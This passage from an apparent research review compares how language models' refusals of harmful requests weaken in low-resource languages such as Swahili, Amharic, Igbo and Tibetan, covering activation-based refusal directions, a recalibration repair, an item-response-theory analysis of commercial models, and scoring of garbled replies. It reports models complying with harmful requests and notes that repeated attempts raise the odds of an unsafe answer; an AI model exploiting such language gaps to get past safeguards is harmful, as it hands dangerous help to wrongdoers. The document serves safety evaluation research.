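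The explanation fits the results better in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), which tested a larger Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Separation was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.09 in the other three languages. However, Ivanova measured separation at a layer chosen for English. The signals for Bashkir and Tajik matched the English one best at other layers, so part of their apparent weakness may come from measuring at the wrong layer.

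*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested whether models understood harmful requests, which neither study above did, by having them write an English summary of each request's goal. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, identified 99.2% of the goals when the requests were in English. When the requests were in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, they identified between 10.0% and 48.4%, depending on the language.

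This is strong evidence that small models understand such languages badly. Even in the best of the four languages, comprehension fell by 51 points, more than the 44-point fall in refusals that Aziz and colleagues found. The difference is larger on the logistic scale, where comprehension fell by about 4.9 units and refusals by about 2.2. The comparison is rough because the two papers share only one model and one low-resource language, and because summarizing requires more than refusing does. But it doesn't support the idea that refusals in small models weaken more than understanding.

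The three models scored close to chance on the knowledge test in four of the low-resource languages, so their low refusal rate on harmless requests doesn't show that they understood the requests either.

The evidence that models understand harmful requests but fail to act on that understanding is stronger for more capable models. In the same comprehension test, two open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters and four commercial models identified between 60.1% and 94.7% of the goals in the four languages. The main experiment gave models a web page that would help with each harmful request. Among requests for which the commercial models had opened the page in English, the share of harmful answers rose from 45% in English to between 66% and 84% in other languages. The pattern doesn't hold for every commercial model and test, since some models refuse less often in English than in other languages.

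Studies of activations in other models are divided on whether weaker refusals come from a failure to recognise harm or a failure to act on it. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examined Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was almost the same in English as in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and they conclude that the weaker refusals are "not a failure to detect harm". Yet the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests was at least a third smaller in the Indian languages, so recognition had weakened there too. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* also favours a failure to act, reporting that in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa the refusal mechanism is present but fails to activate.

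Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found a much weaker signal. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama and Qwen2.5, in Amharic, Hausa, Twi and Swahili. For almost every pair of model and language, the difference between harmful and harmless requests along the English direction was less than 10% of its size in English. The main exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%.

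For Llama in Amharic, the difference was slightly negative, so harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average. A small positive difference could still rank requests well if the scores varied little, but a negative one conflicts with the above-chance ranking that Aziz and colleagues report. The two groups used different requests and different layers, and Aziz and colleagues derived their direction from ten languages rather than from English alone. Any of these could explain the disagreement. Because the result changes with such choices, it is weak evidence that the models recognise harm in Amharic.

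### What the score may be responding to

The score could also separate the requests for reasons that have little to do with harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations from English requests, and the classifiers were more than 98% accurate on requests from the same collections. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the phrasing. A classifier for Llama-3.1-8B still labelled 79% of the innocent versions harmful, but only 4% after the researchers rephrased them. The classifier had mostly learned how harmful requests in the collection were worded.

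Aziz and colleagues drew on some of the same collections, so their score may rely on similar cues. A model could recognize a threatening word or typical phrasing in Swahili without working out what the person wants. This would explain why the ranking was good but the summaries in *Disentangling Language Effects* were poor. The concern is not decisive, because Wang, Wei and colleagues tested only English and mainly used the last layer, while Aziz and colleagues used a middle one.

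Aziz and colleagues tested classifiers based on the score on harmful requests from two other collections. Native speakers had translated the requests in the first, and native speakers of Indonesian and related languages had written or edited those in the second. Neither collection included harmless requests, so the researchers reused the ones from their main experiment. The best classifier for Gemma averaged 93% accuracy across harmful and harmless requests with the first collection and 90% with the second, but differences in style between the harmful and harmless requests could still have helped it. A better test would pair each harmful request with a harmless one in nearly the same words, as Kompella and Mahajan did for Sarvam-30B.

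Even if the score tracks harm, it may not normally affect whether the model refuses. Activations often contain information that researchers can read but that doesn't influence the output. Altering the activations showed that this direction can influence refusals, but not that it normally does when the model processes a request in Khmer.

### Repair by recalibration

If the signal is present but too weak, refusals should be repairable without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues attached a small classifier that reads the harmfulness signal along ten directions and has its own adjustable threshold. When the classifier labels a request harmful, the system strengthens the signal inside the model; otherwise, it suppresses the signal. They first set the threshold using only high-resource languages, then added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language.

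The table gives the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Unmodified | High-resource examples only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the target-language examples, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, about halfway back to the high-resource rate. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.8% to 12.7%, and scores on the knowledge test did not fall. Two existing methods did worse with the same examples. With one, the average gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 33.6 points, no better than in the unmodified models. With the other, the gap was only 6.8 points because the models refused more than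 half of the harmless requests.

The result for Llama fits the idea that scores shift between languages. A threshold from high-resource languages made its refusals less selective, but using a few examples from the target language made them more selective than they were originally. Classifiers that used a random direction and the same examples did worse for all three models, so the examples alone do not explain the improvement.

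But the repair does more than move a threshold, because it adds a classifier to identify harmful requests and then pushes the model towards refusing them. Its success shows that the activations contain usable information, possibly including the wording cues that Wang, Wei and colleagues found. It doesn't show that the unmodified model had recognised the harm and failed to act on it.

The remaining failures differed between models. The classifier had labelled 94% of the harmful requests that Gemma still failed to refuse as harmless. For Qwen, it had labelled 68% of such requests as harmful, but the model failed to refuse them even with the strengthened signal. The most extreme case was Amharic, where the classifier labelled 83.6% of harmful requests as harmful but Qwen refused only 32.2%.

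Qwen2.5's apparent failure to refuse in Amharic may partly reflect its trouble writing the language. Native speakers who reviewed its replies for Oppong and colleagues found severely corrupted Amharic script, and GPT-4o-mini would have counted an unreadable reply as a non-refusal.

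## Commercial models that refuse less often in English

Small open models refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English, but some commercial models refuse fewer in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from five commercial families in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests and their translations into nine other languages, for a total of 3,150 prompts. Three of the languages are low-resource: Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

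Zhang and colleagues ran most of the models at four settings for randomness in word choice, giving 61 combinations of model and setting. Each combination answered every prompt ten times, for about 1.9 million answers in total. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored the answers. Answers counted as safe if they refused or gave only general information. Anything more useful to a wrongdoer counted as unsafe, even if it came with a refusal. The researchers left out incoherent or missing answers, which made up 0.7% of the total.

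| Family | Set-ups | Unsafe answers, all languages | Set-ups least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2% to 6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3% to 4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5% to 11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3% to 28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9% to 3.0% | 4 |

English was the least safe of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 set-ups. Set-ups of the same model behave alike, so it is fairer to count each model once, which makes English the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. If all ten languages were equally safe, English would come last for one or two models by chance. But four of the six are Grok models, which probably share much of their training, so this is better seen as evidence about a few companies than as a general trend. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict.

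The difference is clearly large only in Grok. Its unsafe rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Half of the Grok set-ups used reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These set-ups were much safer in both English and Bengali, and the difference between the two languages was smaller for them.

| Grok set-ups | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Bengali | Difference in points | Difference on the logistic scale |
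|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 22.0% | 12.3% | 9.7 | 0.70 |
| Without reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% | 16.6 | 0.86 |
| With reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.2 | 0.42 |

DeepSeek gave so few unsafe answers that its rates probably differ between languages by no more than a few percentage points. Because of the scale problem, a gap that small could still reflect an equally strong effect. For example, a difference of 0.70 units would lower a model's rate of unsafe answers from 3.0% in English to 1.5% in another language.

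### Item response theory

A raw unsafe rate combines the model's caution, the prompts' difficulty and the language's effect. Zhang and colleagues separated these with item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams.

If two pupils each get seven questions out of ten right but one took a harder test, that pupil has the higher ability despite the equal scores. Item response theory accounts for this by estimating every pupil's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the record of each pupil's answers. A question is rated as difficult if strong pupils often get it wrong, and pupils who get such questions right are rated as more able.

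In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), turns that difference into a probability. A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%.

A fuller version multiplies the difference by the question's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong pupils from weak ones. With a discrimination of 2, one extra unit of ability gives a pupil an 88% chance of answering correctly. With a discrimination close to zero, everyone has about a 50% chance, so the result shows almost nothing about ability.

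Some questions are also harder for one group than for another of equal ability. A maths problem about cricket scores, for instance, may be hard for good mathematicians who have never seen the game. Psychologists call this differential item functioning.

### The formula for a safe answer

Zhang and colleagues put models in the place of pupils and harmful requests in the place of exam questions, and treat a safe answer as a correct one. Their formula is:

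P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

- θ is the safety of the model in English.
- δ is the change in that model's safety in another language. A positive value means that it is safer there than in English.
- β is the hardness of the prompt in English, meaning how readily it draws an unsafe answer.
- γ is the overall difficulty of the language, which is the same for every model and prompt.
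- τ is the extra hardness of one prompt in one language, perhaps because of a bad translation.
- α is the discrimination of the prompt.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. The following example uses invented numbers for two models and a prompt with α = 2 and β = 0.5.

| Case | θ | δ | γ | τ | Safety minus difficulty | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, English | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 88% |
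| Model A, Swahili | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 69% |
| Model A, Swahili, bad translation | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 27% |
| Model B, English | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 35% |
| Model B, Swahili | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 45% |

For Model A in Swahili, safety is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 and difficulty is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. Multiplying the difference of 0.4 by 2 gives σ(0.8), or 69%. Model B is less safe than Model A in both languages, but safer in Swahili than in English because its δ is larger than the added difficulty.

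The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because making a language harder overall has the same effect as making every prompt in it harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose as anchors the 40 prompts whose results differed least between languages, and held τ close to zero for them. For the other prompts, they assumed that most values of τ are small and a few are large.

In the fitted formula, the Grok set-ups without reasoning have the lowest θ, averaging −0.36 compared with 0.92 across all set-ups, and their δ values are mostly positive. Zhang and colleagues take this to confirm that Grok has a real deficit in English. But θ is defined as safety in English, so a low θ with a positive δ only restates the raw result. The fit does show that the reversal remains after adjusting for differences between prompts.

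The researchers also tested the formula on a language they had left out when fitting it. Given one safe and one unsafe answer in that language, the formula rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 87.5% of the time. It had no estimates specific to that language, so the choice of model and prompt must account for much of the variation in safety.

### Did Grok understand the requests?

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether Grok's safe answers came from a failure to understand the language. It found such a failure in 2.2% of answers in the three low-resource languages combined.

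| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |

The check catches only obvious cases of misunderstanding, such as an answer on an unrelated topic or a request for a translation. Under its instructions, every refusal of a harmful request counted as genuine, so a refusal prompted by a single alarming word would count as understanding.

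For hidden misunderstanding to explain the whole difference, Grok would have to misunderstand about 31% of the Javanese requests, 34% of the Swahili ones and 45% of the Bengali ones. This estimate assumes that Grok is as unsafe in every language as in English when it understands a request, and always answers safely when it does not. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, larger open models and commercial models failed to identify 5% to 40% of harmful goals in languages that included Igbo and Lao. Bengali has far more text online than Igbo, so a 45% failure rate in Bengali is hard to believe.

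The order of the languages also counts against this explanation. Javanese produced the most signs of incomprehension, so it should have had the fewest unsafe answers, but Bengali had the fewest. As understanding worsens from English to Bengali to Swahili to Javanese, the unsafe rate drops and then rises, which loss of comprehension alone cannot explain. However, English and Bengali are almost tied on this crude measure of understanding.

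Mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2, are another possible explanation. It agreed with human readers almost perfectly in English and less well in Bengali and Javanese, though the humans read only 30 answers per language. It would have had to miss about 44% of the unsafe Bengali answers to create the difference between English and Bengali. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from the set-ups that were least safe in English. They found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages.

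### Less consistent answers

Zhang and colleagues ran every prompt ten times in each set-up, so they could measure consistency as well as safety. They used entropy, which is zero when all ten answers are safe or all are unsafe, and highest when the answers split evenly. Answers were most consistent in English and least consistent in the low-resource languages.

The unsafe rates do not explain this. Entropy usually rises as a rate approaches 50%, and English had the highest unsafe rate overall, so its answers should have been the least consistent. The English failures must instead be concentrated in prompts that a model answers unsafely nearly every time. In a low-resource language, the same model may refuse a request on one attempt and help on the next.

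Erratic answers are a kind of weakening even when the answers are safer on average. They also matter in practice because someone whose request fails can send it again. If a set-up gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one.

### Translation quality and a second set of requests

Native speakers rated the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations in MultiJail. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. Yet translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Bad translations mattered mainly in extreme cases. The prompts with the largest gaps included six severe mistranslations, some of which turned a slang term for a crime into an everyday activity.

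These translation errors make a request look harmless, so models are more likely to answer it, and the judge may then count the answer as unsafe. Across most languages, better translations were associated with slightly safer answers. Correcting the translations would therefore probably make the other languages look safer and widen the gap with English.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 3,080 prompts from XSafety, the test that *All Languages Matter* introduced. They dropped eight Gemini set-ups because of technical errors. English was again the least safe language in 22 of the remaining 53, though not the same 22. It was no longer the least safe in eight of the 16 Grok set-ups, but had become the least safe in eight of the 12 GPT set-ups.

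So the reversal also occurs outside MultiJail, but which models show it depends on the test. This is likely in part because XSafety includes Bengali but leaves out Swahili and Javanese, the languages in which GPT models often did worst on MultiJail. Without them, English can rank last even if the models are no less safe in English. The XSafety results are also noisier, because the researchers ran the prompts only once.

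### What the language term measures

Zhang and colleagues describe γ as the processing difficulty of a language, but they estimated it only from safety answers. If every model understood Swahili perfectly but refused less often in it, γ would rise just as it would if the models had trouble reading Swahili.

The formula cannot separate γ from an average change in the models' safety. For Swahili, adding 0.5 to γ and to every model's δ leaves all the predictions unchanged. How much of a shift is attributed to the language rather than the models therefore depends on assumptions made before the fitting.

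The estimates make it hard to interpret γ as processing difficulty. Zhang and colleagues count a prompt as harder in another language than in English only if its τ is larger than the absolute value of γ. This rule makes sense only if γ is negative, which would mean that all nine languages, including Javanese, are easier to process than English. A negative γ could plausibly reflect a tendency of these models to answer more safely outside English, but it does not measure how well they process the text.

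The choice of anchor prompts has a similar weakness because it also relied on safety answers. In simulations, the method picked good anchors when translation made as many prompts harder as easier. When translation made half of the prompts harder and none easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were bad, compared with 50% for a random choice. When the simulations used a mix of gaps like that in the real data, 27% were bad.

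A more basic problem is that the study includes no harmless requests for comparison. Grok may give fewer unsafe answers in Bengali because it recognises harm better in that language, or because it declines more requests of every kind. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) describes a model that refused unsafe requests about equally often in most languages, but whose refusal rate for safe requests rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the others. *PowerBench* (2026) reports that two models that could not write usable Swahili refused 86% and 48% of Swahili requests, compared with 8% and 18% of English ones. Both models would look safer in Swahili on a test that contained only harmful requests.

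MultiJail also contains some requests that are not clearly harmful, though all of them are supposed to be. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the English wording of the 315 requests, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to protect a credit card from criminals. Answering such a request is not a safety failure, but the judge could still count a helpful answer to some of the more ambiguous ones as unsafe.

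### Why the small open models behave differently

Aziz and colleagues found that three small open models refused half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Zhang and colleagues found no drop that steep, and the two studies differ in almost every way that could matter.

Part of the contrast comes from scoring. Aziz and colleagues counted garbled replies as failures to refuse, which makes small models look worse in languages they write badly. Zhang and colleagues left out incoherent replies. The studies also tested different languages, and only Swahili is in the low-resource group of both. Gemma, one of the three small models, still refused most harmful requests in Swahili. Some of the lowest refusal rates were in Amharic, which MultiJail does not include.

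Model size is the most obvious explanation, since larger models usually understand low-resource languages better. *Disentangling Language Effects* compares models more cleanly by giving small open, mid-size open and commercial models the same harmful requests. The table shows how often the models chose to open a web page that would help with the request.

| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
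|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14 billion parameters | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| Open, 27–31 billion parameters | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| Commercial | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% |

The commercial models' rate rose by 32 points in the four low-resource languages, about as much as the smallest models' rate, while the mid-size models' rate rose by only 7. This suggests that size is not the main reason, assuming the commercial models are larger than the mid-size ones. But companies rarely disclose the size of commercial models, and the mid-size group contains just two models.

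Commercial models can be very safe on plain questions in many languages and still become less cautious outside English when they have tools. Claude Haiku 4.5, which both studies tested, gave unsafe answers on MultiJail at most 4.4% of the time across the ten languages. When it could use the web tool, it opened the harmful page for 21% of requests in English and 45% in Swahili.

Training explains the split between families better than size does, because Grok and GPT models differ in direction and not just in degree. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes training a later Grok model on examples of reasoning about the company's refusal policy, then using reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests. If xAI trained the earlier models in a similar way, that could help explain why the reasoning versions were so much safer, but not why Bengali was safer than English.

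Training a model to be helpful may transfer between languages as imperfectly as safety training does. If a company used mostly English examples to teach a model to refuse less often, its refusals would fall furthest in English. Nobody has tested this on Grok. Too little testing in English is an unlikely cause. xAI's *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) states that earlier cards mistakenly reported results for English prompts only, so the company was most likely to notice a problem in English.

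The prompts may also contribute to the reversal. People wrote them in English, often in slang, and translating slang into a plain description may make the harm easier to recognise. Zhang and colleagues reply that the prompts would affect all models equally and so could not explain why only some families show the reversal. But an equal effect could still produce this split. If the English wording makes every model slightly less safe, the reversal will appear in models whose safety carries over well to other languages, while in the rest a larger loss of safety outside English will hide the effect of the wording.

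### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested mostly small, cheap models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and companies have since released several generations of stronger ones. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested some newer models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, scoring each answer from 0 for full compliance to 1 for a refusal. Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 both in English and across all four languages, so it showed no reversal. DeepSeek V3.2 scored slightly higher across all four (0.52) than in English alone (0.49), while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower (0.53 against 0.65). None of the four languages is low-resource, so the test cannot show whether Grok still refuses less often in English than in low-resource languages.

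GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores in every language, but only because a separate filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model. These scores measure the product's behavior, not whether the models themselves would have refused.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports results without these extra safeguards. The model gave harmless responses to 94.7% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. These figures pool seven languages, including English, Hindi and Korean, none of which is low-resource. Anthropic tested the model's knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, and reports an average accuracy of 94.0%.

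## Knowledge and safety scored in the same language

A more direct way to find out whether knowledge or safety falls further is to test a model on both in the same language. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TLUE* for Tibetan, a low-resource language with more than seven million speakers. They translated two existing multiple-choice tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had Tibetan specialists correct the translations. The knowledge test has 11,528 questions on 67 subjects, and the safety test has 11,435 questions on topics such as health, privacy, illegal activities and ethics.

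| Model | Knowledge, Tibetan | Safety, Tibetan |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.6% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.2% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31.0% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 25.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.5% | 34.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.4% | 11.6% |

Some models scored below the guessing rate because a reply with no clear choice counts as wrong. GPT-4o made a clear choice on only 57% of the knowledge questions and 65% of the safety questions. In one case it replied that it could not determine the answer and recommended checking a textbook. Of the questions it answered, it got about 30% right on knowledge and 50% on safety, both above the guessing rate.

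Gao and colleagues highlight a drop on ethics questions, one of the largest they point to, from 92.6% on the original test to 24.8% in Tibetan, where guessing would earn 26.0%. However, the two scores appear to come from different models. One table labels both as GPT-4o, but the text attributes the first to GPT-4 and the second to GPT-4o. GPT-4o also gave no usable answer to many questions. If it did so as often on ethics as on the rest of the safety test, it was right on about 38% of the ethics questions it answered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 57.9% on the same questions, so not every model did as badly.

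The overall scores have the same mismatch. Between GPT-4 on the original tests and GPT-4o in Tibetan, the knowledge score fell from 68.9% to 17.5% and the safety score from 89.2% to 32.9%. These are losses of 2.3 and 2.8 units on the logistic scale, so safety seems to have fallen more.

The difference disappears if we count only usable answers and rescale the scores so that guessing earns zero. Knowledge then falls from 59% to 7% and safety from 83% to 21%, a loss of about 2.9 log-odds units for each. This assumes that GPT-4 gave a usable answer to every original question. Even so, the extra loss in safety could easily come from the scoring.

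Choosing the safe option is also different from refusing a request. A model may correctly answer that burglary is illegal and still help someone plan a burglary. The Tibetan test measures whether a model recognises and judges a problem, but not how it acts. A model that declines to answer loses marks because it has not chosen an option. Questions about health also depend partly on general knowledge, which is another reason to expect the two scores to fall together.

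### Replies that are neither refusals nor help

Tests with free replies come closer to measuring refusal, but the replies can be hard to classify. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers read replies from four small models in Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Twi. All four models repeated themselves. AfriqueQwen, a model adapted for African languages, copied out prompts in Twi and inserted Bible verses. Qwen2.5 sometimes switched from Twi to French, Wolof or Yoruba. But a Mistral model also gave a coherent, grammatical reply in Swahili that helped with a harmful request, so a model can understand such a request and still comply, though one example doesn't establish how often this happens.

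Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce a standard refusal phrase, such as one beginning with "Samahani" ("sorry" in Swahili). They used this measure rather than rely on an automated judge to count harmful replies, because so much of the output was unstable. The probability of a refusal phrase averaged about 1%, from which they conclude that the models fail to begin a refusal in more than 98.8% of cases.

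This conclusion is too strong, because a refusal can begin in many other ways. Aziz and colleagues classified actual replies and found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili and Qwen2.5 refused 22.9%. The two studies used different requests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Each rate comes from only 14 prompts, so the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three prompts.

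Two features of the design probably exaggerate the fall. The English prompts are blunt requests for harmful help, while those in the other languages are often framed as role-play, history or folklore. The scoring program also searches for English phrases such as "I can't", so it can count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. But it treats replies of fewer than 20 words as likely refusals, even if they are gibberish, which makes the fall look smaller. Faruna did not measure how well the model understood the prompts.

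*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same harmful requests in English and Igbo. The model did not open the harmful web page for 60.5% of the requests in English and 52.0% in Igbo. This 8.5-point drop suggests that much of the 40-point drop in Faruna's test comes from the prompts and the scoring, although opening a page is not the same as giving harmful help.

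Even with identical prompts, the result depends on how researchers count unusable replies. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in English and helps with the other 10. In a harder language it refuses 45, helps with 15 and produces gibberish for 40. The table shows this hypothetical model's safety score under three scoring rules, along with real figures for four small open models from *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. The real figures cover the models' replies after they opened a harmful page, in English and four low-resource languages.

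| Unusable replies count as | Invented model, English | Invented model, harder language | Small open models, English | Small open models, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 85% | 36% | 47% |
| Nothing (left out) | 90% | 75% | 27% | 32% |
| Failures to refuse | 90% | 45% | 25% | 25% |

The small models look safer in low-resource languages under the first rule and unchanged under the last. Harmful replies fell from 64.3% to 52.7%, but unusable replies rose from 8.2% to 22.0% and refusals stayed at about 25%.

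The fall in harmful replies came from requests the models had failed to understand. Excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the rate of harmful replies to requests the models had not understood fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the low-resource languages. For requests the models understood, the rate was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the low-resource languages.

The share of harmful replies shows how often a user gets dangerous help, while the share of refusals better indicates whether safety training carries over to a new language. Readers can answer both questions if researchers report refusals, harmful replies and unusable replies separately.

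Leaving out unusable replies works only if researchers can detect them. *Minionese* (2026), a safety test in 18 languages, drops a reply if it is in the wrong language, contains too many invalid characters or has fewer than 20 characters. Nearly all replies passed, and the paper concludes that poor output does not explain the differences in safety. But a sentence repeated ten times or a fluent paragraph on the wrong subject would also pass. The native speakers who worked with Oppong and colleagues found frequent repetition in a Llama model's replies, and *Minionese* tested a Llama model of similar size.

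### The available pairs

Two other studies provide paired scores. *AfriGuard* used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate replies for safety and linguistic quality in English and ten African languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* scored how many harmful goals the models understood, and the table pairs those scores with the share of harmful pages the models left unopened.

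The Tibetan rows start from the original tests, and all the others start from English. The last two columns give the losses on the logistic scale.

| Models and language | Competence | Safety | Competence loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiple-choice tests** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Tibetan | 53.2% to 3.4% | 80.4% to 11.6% | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4, then GPT-4o, Tibetan | 68.9% to 17.5% | 89.2% to 32.9% | 2.3 | 2.8 |
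| **Ratings of replies** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ten African languages | 99.0 to 86.2 | 98.8 to 96.7 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, ten African languages | 93.3 to 69.0 | 87.8 to 82.7 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ten African languages | 73.5 to 46.8 | 87.5 to 68.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ten African languages | 74.1 to 8.4 | 76.0 to 32.2 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| **Goals understood and pages left unopened** | | | | |
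| Four commercial models, Hindi | 99.8% to 97.8% | 60.9% to 56.6% | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Four commercial models, Swahili | 99.8% to 90.8% | 60.9% to 45.0% | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Four commercial models, Lao | 99.8% to 94.7% | 60.9% to 24.2% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Four commercial models, Igbo | 99.8% to 73.5% | 60.9% to 26.7% | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Two mid-size open models, Igbo | 99.7% to 60.1% | 66.9% to 58.7% | 5.4 | 0.4 |
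| Four small open models, Hindi | 99.2% to 82.3% | 38.3% to 16.9% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Four small open models, Igbo | 99.2% to 10.0% | 38.3% to 7.8% | 7.0 | 2.0 |

In percentage points, safety fell further than competence in seven of the 13 rows. On the logistic scale, it clearly fell further in only one, which compares GPT-4 with GPT-4o. For Gemma 4 31B, the two losses were almost equal.

The logistic figures for understanding are less precise than they look, because the scores start close to 100% and the logistic scale is very sensitive near its ends. The commercial models misunderstood only two or three of nearly 1,200 requests in English. Four more mistakes in English would have reduced their competence loss in every language by about 0.9 units, though competence would still have fallen further.

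The ratings in *AfriGuard* do not depend on the choice of scale in the same way. Linguistic quality fell by more percentage points than safety for all ten models tested, including the six not in the table. This result is stronger because the scoring rules give incoherent replies a low safety score, so poor language should have lowered the safety ratings too.

But linguistic quality reflects how well a model writes, and a model may understand Yoruba better than it writes it. The safety rating also covers harmless requests, so it is not a refusal rate. Human reviewers of replies in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with at least 87% of the judge's labels.

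*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The institutes assessed the models' safeguards, the quality of their refusals and the reliability of an automated judge. They did not aim to measure ordinary competence, so the paper adds no pairs to the table.

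### Do understanding and caution fall together?

State-trace analysis does not depend on the choice of scale. If a single factor, such as familiarity with a language, drives both understanding and caution, a model should open fewer harmful pages in the languages it understands better. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* reports both measures for each model, so we can test this prediction.

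| Language | GPT-4.1, understood | GPT-4.1, unopened | Claude Haiku 4.5, understood | Claude Haiku 4.5, unopened | Gemini 2.5 Flash, understood | Gemini 2.5 Flash, unopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0% | 53.7% | 99.3% | 78.7% | 100.0% | 60.5% |
| Chinese | 98.0% | 35.8% | 99.7% | 76.4% | 98.6% | 56.1% |
| Hindi | 96.6% | 35.1% | 97.3% | 75.3% | 99.0% | 60.1% |
| Swahili | 95.9% | 29.7% | 89.9% | 55.1% | 94.6% | 55.3% |
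| Haitian Creole | 95.3% | 21.3% | 82.4% | 26.4% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Lao | 94.3% | 11.5% | 88.2% | 42.9% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Igbo | 82.4% | 11.5% | 57.4% | 22.6% | 85.5% | 52.0% |

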